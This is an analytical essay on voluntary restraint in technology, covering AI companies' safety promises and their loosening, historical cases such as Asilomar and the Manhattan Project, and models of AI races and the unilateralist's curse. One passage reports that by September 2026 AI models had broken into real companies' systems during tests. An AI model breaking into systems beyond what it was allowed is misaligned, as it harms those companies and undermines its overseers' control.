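The companies have been better at publishing information than at promising to stop. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all release safety evaluations of their main models, though not always on time. Google, for example, published its safety evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after making the model available in March 2025. Anthropic now also promises a risk report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, Anthropic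 must describe those rivals and its efforts to get governments to act, and both its board and the trust must approve.

Anthropic must get outside review of these reports only if the trust asks for it, or if a model could transform research and the public version leaves out important information. The company has also promised not to use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a summary of one critic's case, Anthropic had put such clauses in earlier severance agreements and backed away from them only after OpenAI faced public criticism for the same practice.

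Companies have sometimes held back whole models. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built and released a copy. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly because it feared setting off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first.

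Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot in 2022 is the clearest case of a company giving up something valuable, since ChatGPT's early release made OpenAI famous. It also supports the race argument, because Anthropic's restraint delayed the public release of such chatbots by only a few months.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made the newest promises together on 29 September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as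 "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as a framework of self-regulation.

In December the White House added a deadline of 31 December for the companies to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Firm dates make it easy to check whether a company has complied, which was never true of OpenAI's charter. But a company can hire an auditor on time without slowing its development of AI.

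### How the promises held up

The table applies the tests of durability to each promise.

| Promise | Obeyed? | Lasted once costly? | Reason for any loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: assist a careful rival close to success | Never invoked | Untested | None announced |
| Google, 2018: no AI weapons | Apparently, until 2025 | For a while; Google removed it after more than six years | Competition between countries |
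| OpenAI, 2019: hold back the full GPT-2 | Yes, for nine months | Small sacrifice | Little sign of misuse; a copy already existed |
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of secured computing for alignment | No, according to Fortune's sources | No; the team lasted ten months | No evidence of less danger |
| Anthropic, 2023: test models and apply third-level safeguards | Mostly, with admitted lapses | Yes, at a cost it called reasonable | Practical difficulties with testing; security standard narrowed |
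| Anthropic, 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | No pause announced under it | No; Anthropic withdrew it first | Competition, weak regulation and unclear tests |
| Six companies, 2026: safety teams and auditors | Too early to tell; first deadline 31 December | Untested | None so far |

GPT-2 is the only case in which a company relaxed a restraint partly because the feared harm had not appeared. The NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA in a similar way, but OpenAI had only nine months of observation and no equivalent of the mouse experiments.

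The table leaves out Anthropic's November 2026 decision to delay training its next model, because the company had not clearly promised to do so. The delay may prove a larger sacrifice than anything the 2023 policy required. But Anthropic chose when the delay began and can choose when it ends, whereas the 2023 policy would have tied that decision to whether the safeguards were ready.

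## What causes some experts to shift while others with the same facts do not?

Yann LeCun has watched the same AI systems improve as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. By the spring of 1945 everyone at Los Alamos knew that Germany was beaten, but Joseph Rotblat was almost the only one to have left. Since people with the same information so often disagree, something besides the information must help to decide who shifts. There are at least five possible explanations, and they predict different things:

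1. New evidence of harm. An accident, an experiment or a measurement shows that the technology hurts people. Shifts should follow such events, and most people who see the evidence should move together.
2. An argument that removes a premise. People stop believing something that had made the work seem right or safe. This can happen without any new observation, and those who don't shift should be able to name the step they reject.
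3. Loss of the original reason for building. People who joined for that reason should shift when it disappears, while people who joined for other reasons carry on.
4. Time and distance from the work. People with spare time and secure jobs should shift before colleagues who are racing to finish.
5. Interest in keeping control or standing. Experts should call for restraint when outsiders threaten to regulate them, and should prefer limits that leave experts in charge.

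The table shows which of these factors were present when each group acted. A factor can be present without causing anything, so the table is better for ruling out explanations than for confirming them.

| Case | New evidence of harm | Argument | Lost reason | Time or distance | Control or standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago physicists, 1945 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No sign |
| Hydrogen bomb advisers, 1949 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No sign |
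| Geneticists worried about chemicals, about 1969 | Little | An old one | No | Yes | Partly |
| Molecular biologists, 1971–74 | No | Yes | No | No | Only later |
| Singularitarians, about 2002 | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No sign |
| Influenza researchers, 2012 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gene-editing researchers, 2015 | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Mirror-life researchers, 2023–24 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No sign |
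| Hinton and Bengio, 2023 | Of power, not harm | Mostly old ones | No | Partly | No sign |
| Heads of AI laboratories, 2026 | Some, in tests | Unclear | No | No | Disputed |

These shifts hardly ever followed actual harm. The Franck Report predates the first test explosion, and the biologists stopped before recombinant DNA had made anyone ill. The heads of the AI laboratories are the main exception, because by September 2026 models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. It is hard to tell how much these break-ins influenced them.

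Hinton and Bengio had new evidence of what AI could do, rather than of harm it was doing. Evidence that a technology works doesn't always make people more cautious. In 1951 a workable design for the hydrogen bomb ended the official advisers' opposition to it, whereas in 2023 a working chatbot made Bengio start to worry. One reason may be that the physicists mainly feared an enemy having a hydrogen bomb, so learning that it could work made them want one too. Bengio feared that advanced AI might be dangerous whoever built it.

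Two of the explanations overlap in Eliezer Yudkowsky's case, because his belief that a superintelligence would be moral was both a premise of his argument and his reason for wanting to build one. He lost that reason when he found a mistake in his own thinking, whereas the Chicago physicists lost theirs when Germany surrendered.

### The geneticists and chemical mutagens

Much of what we know about these shifts comes from the recollections of a few famous people. In *Chemical Consequences* (2004), the sociologist Scott Frickel studied a less famous case more systematically, counting the members, meetings and publications of a movement against environmental mutagens, chemicals in everyday use that might damage people's genes.

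In 1941 the geneticist Charlotte Auerbach and the pharmacologist John Michael Robson discovered in Edinburgh that mustard gas causes mutations. For more than 20 years geneticists used such chemicals mainly as tools, to produce mutants they could study. Then in the late 1960s some of them began to warn that pesticides, food additives and drugs might be causing mutations that people would pass on to their descendants. In early 1969 they founded the Environmental Mutagen Society, which grew from 87 members that June to 452 a year later. The sociologist Scott Frickel counted conferences, training courses, new societies and similar events. He found fewer than two a year from 1964 to 1968, twelve in 1969, and an average of thirteen a year through 1976.

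New knowledge cannot explain this sudden growth. Frickel found that the movement's basic claims had been common knowledge among geneticists for at least fifteen years. According to *Genes and Environment*, a Japanese account of the field, some chemicals were known to cause mutations before the 1950s, and the subject long remained a matter for geneticists.

The argument was old too. Joshua Lederberg, who later opposed the Asilomar statement on recombinant DNA, wrote to a colleague in 1950 that chemical mutagens might be as serious a problem as the careless use of radiation, and he published a warning in 1955. At a conference in Princeton in 1960, the pharmacologist Avram Goldstein suggested that caffeine might be an important cause of human mutations. The microbiologist Sol Goodgal objected that scientists should not raise issues "not based on fact". Lederberg answered that nobody would do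 anything without "a minimum of public excitement". Both positions were reasonable, because nobody knew whether the chemicals that caused mutations in bacteria or flies also caused them in people. By 1968 scientists still did not know, but many more of them were willing to act.

Frickel thinks the main change was in the institutions around these scientists. In about 1964 Alexander Hollaender, who ran the biology division at Oak Ridge, tried to start a programme on chemical mutagens. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was paying him to study radiation, turned him down, as did universities, chemical companies and scientific societies. By the end of the decade the commission's budget was shrinking and its laboratories needed money from elsewhere. In 1969 work outside the nuclear field was 14 per cent of Oak Ridge's research but less than 1 per cent at the other national laboratories. The government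 was also creating new agencies for environmental health. Allen (2005), reviewing Frickel's book, credits the field's rise to talented scientists helped by new money, new laboratories, environmental activism and government interest.

The movement's leaders were established enough to take a risk. Of the society's 24 officers and councillors in August 1970, about 70 per cent were between 40 and 55, and all those at universities had tenure. This fits the idea that people speak out once their careers are safe. But senior people run most scientific societies, and Frickel did not compare these leaders with similar geneticists who stayed out.

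The geneticists were also asking for restraint mainly from other people. They wanted chemical companies to test their products, while they kept using mutagens in their own laboratories. In 1976 Congress passed a law whose requirements for new chemicals included mutation tests, which created a market for the geneticists' skills.

Lederberg warned early about chemical mutagens but voted against the Asilomar restrictions on recombinant DNA in 1975. Self-interest could explain the difference, since restrictions on chemicals would have burdened manufacturers, while those on recombinant DNA burdened biologists like him. But the evidence of harm also differed, because experiments had shown that some chemicals cause mutations and nobody had shown that recombinant DNA made anyone ill.

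Auerbach, who had helped discover chemical mutagens, was not drawn to the cause in the 1960s. She later recalled seeing no fun in checking individual chemicals, because she would only have been "testing the hypotheses of chemists". Many physicists at Los Alamos stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Curiosity can lead experts to keep building a technology or to avoid studying a danger they find dull.

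### How one worried person becomes a movement

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), Frickel and Gross tried to explain how scientists organise to change their own fields. Muehlhauser lists the theory's four main propositions in the introduction to a 2014 interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the field's direction. It is more likely to succeed if it has access to money, jobs and other resources, if its members have places to meet possible recruits regularly, and if they present their ideas in a way that fits the concerns of people in the field.

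High status helped Paul Berg in 1974 and Hinton and Bengio in 2023. Yudkowsky had none when he changed his mind. He spent the next two decades building a movement mostly outside the universities, and his institute credited Hinton and Bengio with doing much to make its worries respectable. This suggests that status matters more for spreading a concern than for arriving at it.

Regular contact seems to matter even for the first change of mind. Berg changed his mind after Robert Pollack telephoned him. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi turned against the hydrogen bomb during a weekend of argument with James Conant and others. Hans Bethe refused to work on it after talking to Victor Weisskopf. None of the five explanations predicts this pattern. An argument may be more persuasive when it comes from someone a scientist respects and has to answer in person.

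Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas are "necessary but insufficient" to explain why one side wins. He also warned that individual case studies reveal little about the wider forces behind such movements, and wanted researchers to compare fields and countries. His theory is more useful for explaining why a concern spread in 1969 than why Lederberg had it in 1950.

### People who knew as much and did not shift

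Chicago and Los Alamos are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Both laboratories belonged to the Manhattan Project and heard the same news from Germany, so Germany's defeat alone cannot explain why protest was common at Chicago and rare at Los Alamos. Chicago had a slower pace of work, but it also had Leo Szilard, and we cannot tell how much his colleagues would have protested without him.

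Spare time was not enough to change the mind of Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory and supported using the bomb. Byers attributes Compton's disagreement with Franck's group largely to political philosophy. Compton once asked General Groves whether he would put the welfare of the United States above that of mankind. Groves said that mankind came first, but challenged him to name an agency that could serve it better than the United States. Compton admired this answer. In a 1946 essay, he proposed keeping the peace with a world police force that had its own air force and atomic bombs.

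Compton and Franck agreed that the American monopoly would be brief. Franck concluded that the United States should avoid a surprise attack that would make other countries distrust it, while Compton concluded that it should hurry to set up the police force. They disagreed about whom to trust with the bomb, which more knowledge of physics could not have settled. Byers considers whether Europeans such as Franck were simply more suspicious of governments than Americans were, but points out that many Americans agreed with Franck.

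Edward Teller still had a reason to build nuclear weapons after Germany's defeat. The hydrogen bomb had fascinated him since 1942, and by 1949 he could point to a Soviet atomic bomb. His case supports the idea that people keep building while their original reason lasts or they find another. That idea is hard to test, though, because people who want to continue can usually find another reason.

Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had more to lose from a moratorium on recombinant DNA than almost anyone, since they had developed the method that alarmed their colleagues. Both signed the 1974 letter calling for one anyway, against their own interest. Cohen voted against the Asilomar statement the next year, and Grace mentions that both men have criticised the process. Their example shows that scientists can take a danger seriously enough to stop work for a few months and still think the resulting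 rules are bad.

The explanation based on arguments fits LeCun and Ben Goertzel well because both can say exactly where they disagree. LeCun denies that intelligence would make a machine want power. Goertzel doubted that an AI would improve too suddenly for people to respond. But both men were also building AI, which gave them reasons to find the warnings unconvincing. Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers on neural networks, so they also had reasons to resist the warnings, but they shifted anyway. Professional interest therefore probably does not always determine an expert's view, though their shift does not show how much it influences LeCun.

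Comparing these cases rules out some simple explanations. People often shift before they see any harm. Losing the original reason for joining a project is not always enough to cause a shift, since most of Rotblat's colleagues carried on after losing theirs. Fear of regulation came too late to start Berg's shift, but it explains much of the influenza pause in 2012.

The available evidence cannot separate belief from self-interest in people like LeCun and Goertzel, because each could have shaped the other for years. A study that followed the same researchers over time, recording their jobs, their beliefs and the arguments they had heard, might separate them better, though it would still have to account for people choosing jobs partly because of what they believe.

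### Do communities convert or divide?

Experts with the same facts usually divide. Rotblat left Los Alamos, while the others finished the bomb. The government built the hydrogen bomb against its advisers' recommendation, eventually with help from Fermi, who had been one of those advisers. In surveys of machine learning researchers, the median estimate of the risk of a catastrophe was 5 per cent both before and after ChatGPT. In *Disrupting Science*, Moore (2007) studied American scientists who opposed their profession's ties to the military between 1945 and 1975, and found that the most active critics were a small minority, although they ranged from graduate students to Nobel laureates.

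Biologists apparently all kept to the 1974 moratorium, which makes them look like an exception, but many disliked it and may have complied without agreeing. Mirror life may be closer to a real conversion, since several scientists who signed the 2024 warning had hoped to make mirror bacteria. But colleagues who were not convinced had no reason to sign, so the list of authors does not show how many disagreed.

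Some experts who shift later reverse themselves. The biochemist Bruce Ames invented a quick test for mutagens in the 1970s, which made him a hero to environmentalists. He later called the fears about chemicals overblown, according to Distillations. James Watson had reversed himself much faster over recombinant DNA.

A divided community can rarely stop a technology by persuasion alone, because persuading most of a large field may only change who builds it. Suppose five laboratories could build something and each has a 90 per cent chance of deciding not to. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. With 50 laboratories, it falls to about half of 1 per cent. Real laboratories influence one another, so the true chance could be much higher, or lower if each expects the others to go ahead.

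### Defending authority and giving it away

Scientists who call for restraint also have to decide which questions are theirs to answer. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) argued that scientists draw the line between science and other activities wherever it best serves their professional goals, such as winning authority and funding or keeping politicians out of their research. He called this "boundary-work". For example, the Victorian physicist John Tyndall competed with both clergymen and engineers for public respect, and he emphasised whichever qualities of science best set it apart from the rival he was facing.

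People on both sides drew such boundaries in 1945. Franck's committee wrote that its knowledge of the science obliged it to advise the government on the political problems. The Scientific Panel said it had no special competence in politics but still advised using the bomb. Thirty years later, the organisers at Asilomar kept the discussion to laboratory hazards, on which they could claim expertise. Boundary-work helps explain which questions scientists claim and which limits they propose, but it is less useful for predicting who will shift, because both sides do it.

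Moore objects that studies of boundary-work usually assume that scientists never knowingly give up authority. She describes several groups that risked doing so. In the early 1950s, the pacifists of the Society for Social Responsibility in Science refused to do military research while the government was investigating scientists for disloyalty. Later in the decade, the Committee for Nuclear Information gave the public facts about fallout so that citizens could judge nuclear testing for themselves. In the late 1960s, Science for the People went further and tried to give scientific knowledge directly to ordinary people.

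According to Moore, the founders of these groups belonged to religious, political and professional circles that were questioning their own roles, and some of these circles encouraged sacrifice for a greater good. Janet Mertz's story partly fits this, since she had taken Ethan Signer's course before she gave up her experiment. But Moore studied people who had already organised, so her cases cannot show how many scientists with similar friends and beliefs went on doing military work.

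Moore also found that when scientists argued in public, they lost some of their authority because people could see that experts disagreed about values. Yet scientific knowledge gained authority, since everyone in a political dispute now wanted it on their side. If she is right, experts who shift may weaken their profession's influence while making its subject more important.

### Does alarm advertise the technology?

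Some sceptics think that warnings mainly benefit the people who make them. They argue that a company promotes its product by calling it powerful enough to threaten humanity, and that its staff become the experts whom governments must consult. David Sacks, the former Trump administration official, and LeCun have both made versions of this charge against AI companies.

There is good evidence that warning about a technology can attract money. Szilard's warning about German bombs helped win the first government money for American fission research. Anthropic's warnings did not deter investors, and its shares even rose when it delayed training its next model. The geneticists Frickel studied also benefited. The new National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences made tests for mutagens the main part of its request to Congress for more money, and the 1976 law brought work to private testing laboratories.

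But people who benefit from a warning may have given it for other reasons. If people raised alarms mostly to promote products, the alarms should come mainly from those with something to sell. Yudkowsky had no product in 2002, and Mertz gave up an experiment because of her worries. Hinton and Bengio have asked governments to prohibit superintelligence, which several companies are trying to build. LeCun has an AI company to promote, and he plays down the danger.

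This reply works less well for the heads of AI companies, who both warn about their products and sell them. Whether they accept limits that would cost them money is better evidence of what they believe than their warnings are. So far they have accepted few, but we would expect the same from people who sincerely fear the technology and think a rival would build it anyway.

A warning that benefits the person making it can still be true. The geneticists gained jobs and laboratories, but some chemicals do cause mutations. It is much less clear how much these chemicals have harmed later generations. In 1968 the geneticists asked for a programme to monitor human populations for new mutations, but when Frickel published his book in 2004, scientists had still done very little of this monitoring.

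## What makes a commitment to restraint last?

A voluntary commitment holds only while everyone who could break it decides not to. That becomes less likely as more people gain the ability, even if they all mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. They imagine several people who can each take a step that affects everybody, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each takes the step if they think it would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, most of them may see that, but one person who misjudges it will still take the step.

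If each of *n* actors independently goes ahead with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5 per cent, that chance is about 23 per cent for 5 actors and 64 per cent for 20. Waiting has the same effect as adding actors. If 5 actors reconsider once a year, and each decision is independent of the last, there are 20 chances to break the commitment in four years. This is one reason a seven-month moratorium, like the biologists' in 1974, is much easier to keep than a permanent one.

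This can happen even when nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues treat each estimate as the true value plus a random error that is equally likely to be positive or negative. If the step is harmful by one standard deviation of that error, each actor has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With only four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 per cent.

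In 1939 Joseph Rotblat noticed that fission released extra neutrons and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, which by one account set off the British bomb project. But George Thomson had already decided to warn the British government, so Rotblat's silence would probably have changed little. Several physicists were able to reach the same conclusion, and one of them was likely to speak.

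### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that actors decide independently, but scientists read the same papers and talk to each other. If 20 actors always made the same mistakes, the chance of a breach would stay at 5 per cent, the same as for one actor. Influence can also increase the risk, because a laboratory that would have waited may go ahead once a rival has.

The formula also gives every actor the same probability. Suppose 19 laboratories would never take the step and a twentieth certainly would. The average probability is still 5 per cent, but a breach is certain. Heritable gene editing was closer to this situation, since He Jiankui made edited babies while most scientists who could have done so held back.

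A careful actor should also ask why nobody else has acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* gives an example in which 15 people each have a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly whether publishing a paper would be good. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their own judgement, somebody will publish it about 99 per cent of the time. If they instead treat the fact that nobody else has published as evidence against publishing, each person who likes the idea should publish with a probability of only about 15 per cent. This reduces the chance that a harmful paper appears to about 43 per cent, but the group will also suppress a good paper about 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

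Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do such calculations in practice. They suggest that actors share what they know, hold a vote or follow an existing institution, and then comply even if they still disagree. They cite the 1974 moratorium as an example of a group creating its own procedure. Deciding who should vote is harder. If only people able to do the dangerous work take part, those who never learned it because they thought it too dangerous have no say. Asilomar, which the field largely ran for itself, had a version of this problem.

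Deferring to the group can also prevent useful acts of defiance. Bostrom and colleagues admit that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had followed their rule. They add that people may remember bold successes better than bold failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* still takes the admission as a concession that history does not support them. Some people who raised alarms were also unilateralists. Edward Ziff published his warning about recombinant DNA before the National Academy's committee had met, and a strong norm of conformity might have silenced him too.

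Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually keep the problem under control. For instance, a chemist who is too optimistic about a new drug can safely pass it on, because later trials exist to catch side effects. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated products and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three groups. His example of a rare disaster risk is influenza research, whose defenders relied on ordinary safety reviews that were not designed for catastrophes and were often done by colleagues with similar priorities.

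### When the actors are also rivals

The people in these examples all want the same thing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams that each want to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has five variables:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*.
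- *s* is the team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and then avoids disaster with probability *s*.
- *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
- *e* is enmity. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 start out completely safe, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, which is worth 0.01. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, which happens half the time, so the expected loss is 0.005. The cut is therefore a net gain, so both teams make it.

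As they keep cutting, winning becomes worth less because it more often ends in disaster. When *s* reaches 0.5, a further cut gains 0.01 × 0.5 and costs 0.005, so they stop. The chance of disaster is now 50 per cent. In general the teams settle at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1, and the risk is 1 − *s*. With *μ* = 1 the results are:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
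|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | 50% | 80% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

Extra teams add danger because each team then has a smaller chance of winning, and so is less likely to be the one whose recklessness causes the disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) mentions a similar result from another recent model, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

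The race also becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capability. For two enemies, this knowledge raises the risk from 50 to about 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts more corners. The model assumes that teams cannot make agreements. When they can, they need to know whether the others are complying, so the result is not a general case for secrecy.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two developers who can agree to go no faster than safety allows, but who each discover cheating only after a delay. If the risk of disaster is low, no such agreement holds. If the risk is high enough, an agreement can hold however long the delay. At intermediate levels of risk, it can hold only if cheating is discovered quickly. Even when an agreement can hold, both sides may end up racing, because racing is always a stable outcome too. Distrust can do more damage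 than delay. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that doubt their rivals' rationality may race in every equilibrium.

The percentages in the 2013 model are only illustrations, because nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real developers. In the model, all teams have the same enmity, choose their safety level once and cannot decide against building the technology. There are also no governments, and a team that comes second gains no more than one that comes last.

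Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop one of these restrictions by letting each of two countries choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both countries think losing control of a superintelligence would be bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it less, they race, especially when nearly level. Under some conditions, the leader would rather pause but the country behind sees a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, though anyone can check their mathematics.

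*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who fell behind became more willing to take the unsafe option. Their general attitude to risk did not significantly predict their choices once the researchers controlled for the state of the race. A laboratory game has small stakes, but the result suggests that choosing cautious leaders may not be enough to keep a company cautious once it is losing.

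### What helped at Asilomar, and whether it helped elsewhere

Grace listed the features that participants and observers thought had helped the biologists agree on limits and keep to them. Funders made the rules a condition of grants. The field was small, which the astronomer Martin Rees suspects made a voluntary consensus easier. Reporters attended, so the conference did not look like what Paul Berg called "a secretive meeting of scientists". The scientists feared lawsuits and legislation, and few companies were involved yet. The table shows whether the other cases had these features.

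| Case | Funders enforced it | Small field | Press attention | Fear of lawsuits | Threat of law | Little commerce | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | At first | Scientists kept the moratorium; rules still exist |
| Fission papers, 1939 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Mostly | Failed within weeks |
| Fission papers, 1940 | No | Yes | No | No | No | Mostly | Held, then became state secrecy |
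| Hydrogen bomb, 1949 | No; the funder built it | Yes | Little | No | No | Yes | President overruled it in three months |
| H5N1 influenza, 2012 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No sign | Yes | Yes | Researchers ended it after a year |
| Heritable gene editing, 2015 | Many countries banned it | No | Yes | No sign | Yes | At first | One known breach |
| Mirror life, 2024 | From 2026, in the US | Yes | Some | No sign | Some | Yes | No known breach |
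| AI companies, from 2023 | No | Few leading companies | Yes | Unclear | Yes | No | Anthropic withdrew its main promise to pause |

The two attempts to hold back fission papers had the same features from Grace's list, but one failed and the other worked. Something outside the list must have made the difference, most likely the German advance in 1940 and the backing of the National Academy. The influenza pause had most of the listed features but ended after a year. The list is a reasonable account of Asilomar, but it comes largely from people who were there, and some of the features may not have contributed to Asilomar's success.

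Enforcement by funders is still the feature most likely to matter over a long period. Grace points out that biologists kept to the moratorium before the NIH attached any rules to its grants. But that period lasted only months, and everyone was paying attention. Grant conditions keep working after scientists have lost interest in the danger or changed jobs.

Commerce has more mixed effects than the list suggests. Berg told Grace that the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in banning the research. Yet companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* contrasts the academic scientists of 1975, who were used to collaborating across universities, with today's AI developers, most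 of whom work for competing companies. A company that stops training its models risks falling behind its rivals, a risk it wouldn't take by buying better laboratory equipment.

### Looking beyond the famous cases

Maas and AI Impacts have both searched for more examples of restraint. Maas searched broadly, and many of his roughly 160 candidates still need investigation. In his article for Verfassungsblog, he sorts some of them by their apparent causes. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's shoguns banned firearms for 250 years. Governments abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

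Maas finds only a few cases where real concern about risk, treaties, reputation or public opinion seems to have been decisive. Some of his explanations are also disputable. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries might explain it just as well.

He thinks actors have found it easier to give up a technology on their own when it would take a long time to build, might never pay off and had no profitable uses along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. AI mostly lacks these features, since companies can sell each new model while they work on the next. However, there may be more restraint in AI than outsiders can observe. Chappidi and Singh (2026) note in *To Build or Not to Build?* that outsiders can see little of how developers decide whether to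 build a system.

AI Impacts searched for something narrower. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up over harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers brainstormed, asked other people and searched related writing, then chose promising examples to study. AI Impacts lists three that they have investigated:

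| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements; accidents |
| Trials that deliberately infect vaccine volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards get blamed for harm but little credit for benefits |

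In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) concludes that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable regulation supports them. He also observes that restraint can sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown them to be safe, but showing that would require experiments. Countries that built few nuclear plants did not learn to build them cheaply, so they had less reason to build more. A restraint may therefore last because it prevents people from collecting the evidence that would end it.

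Norms can also collapse quickly. Scientists avoided geoengineering research for decades, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the editor had enough standing to change what everyone else considered acceptable.

Korzekwa's main doubt about his cases is whether anyone could have profited from what was given up. Faster vaccine trials might have saved many lives, but it is unclear how much Pfizer or Moderna could have profited from them. If they could have made very little, they gave up much less than the table suggests. AI companies have a clearer prospect of profit. Both collections also started by looking for cases of restraint, so they cannot show how often people with similar worries tried restraint and failed.

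### Does self-regulation prepare the way for law or prevent it?

An essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that voluntary moratoria have rarely, if ever, been enough, especially once a technology leaves the laboratory. It recommends that outsiders help set the limits, because scientists cannot predict how people will use their inventions. An article in Harvard International Review also questions the scientists' motives, since the biologists at Asilomar accepted restrictions partly to make government oversight seem less necessary.

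The history of recombinant DNA supports both sides. The NIH guidelines helped persuade Congress that it did not need to legislate, but they also gave cities a draft for local rules. Cambridge added its own biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, and citizens' groups in places such as Ann Arbor, Princeton and San Diego worked out their own rules. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The essay credits the trust that public debate created, but having Harvard and MIT in the city must also have helped. We can safely conclude only that local law did not drive the industry away.

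AI companies' safety policies have also led to law, since several governments now require the largest developers to publish such a policy. These laws mostly require what the leading companies were already doing. A company that has paid for a safeguard benefits if its rivals have to pay for it too, whereas a law requiring it to pause would impose a new sacrifice. Self-regulation probably leads to law most easily when the law requires little more than the industry has already accepted.

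Law matters most for those who never joined the voluntary agreement, such as companies that take no NIH money. Legal penalties can apply to them, though perhaps too late to prevent the act, as with He Jiankui.

### Does regular review keep rules honest?

Berg told Grace that the biologists had designed their guidelines to be reviewed periodically. He said that scientists made huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious harm, and that the rules for ordinary experiments "withered away". But the Harvard geneticist George Church told her that every recombinant DNA experiment still needed approval. The guidelines still exist, and the NIH had changed them nearly 30 times by 2010, but they now place few constraints on most researchers. Berg and Church in effect disagreed about whether a rule has lasted once it requires very little.

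Without review, a bad restraint can do harm for decades, as the ban on strep A vaccine trials did. Review can also improve a practice that people want to keep. After some well-known mistakes in identifying fingerprints, expert panels reassessed the science and developed better training.

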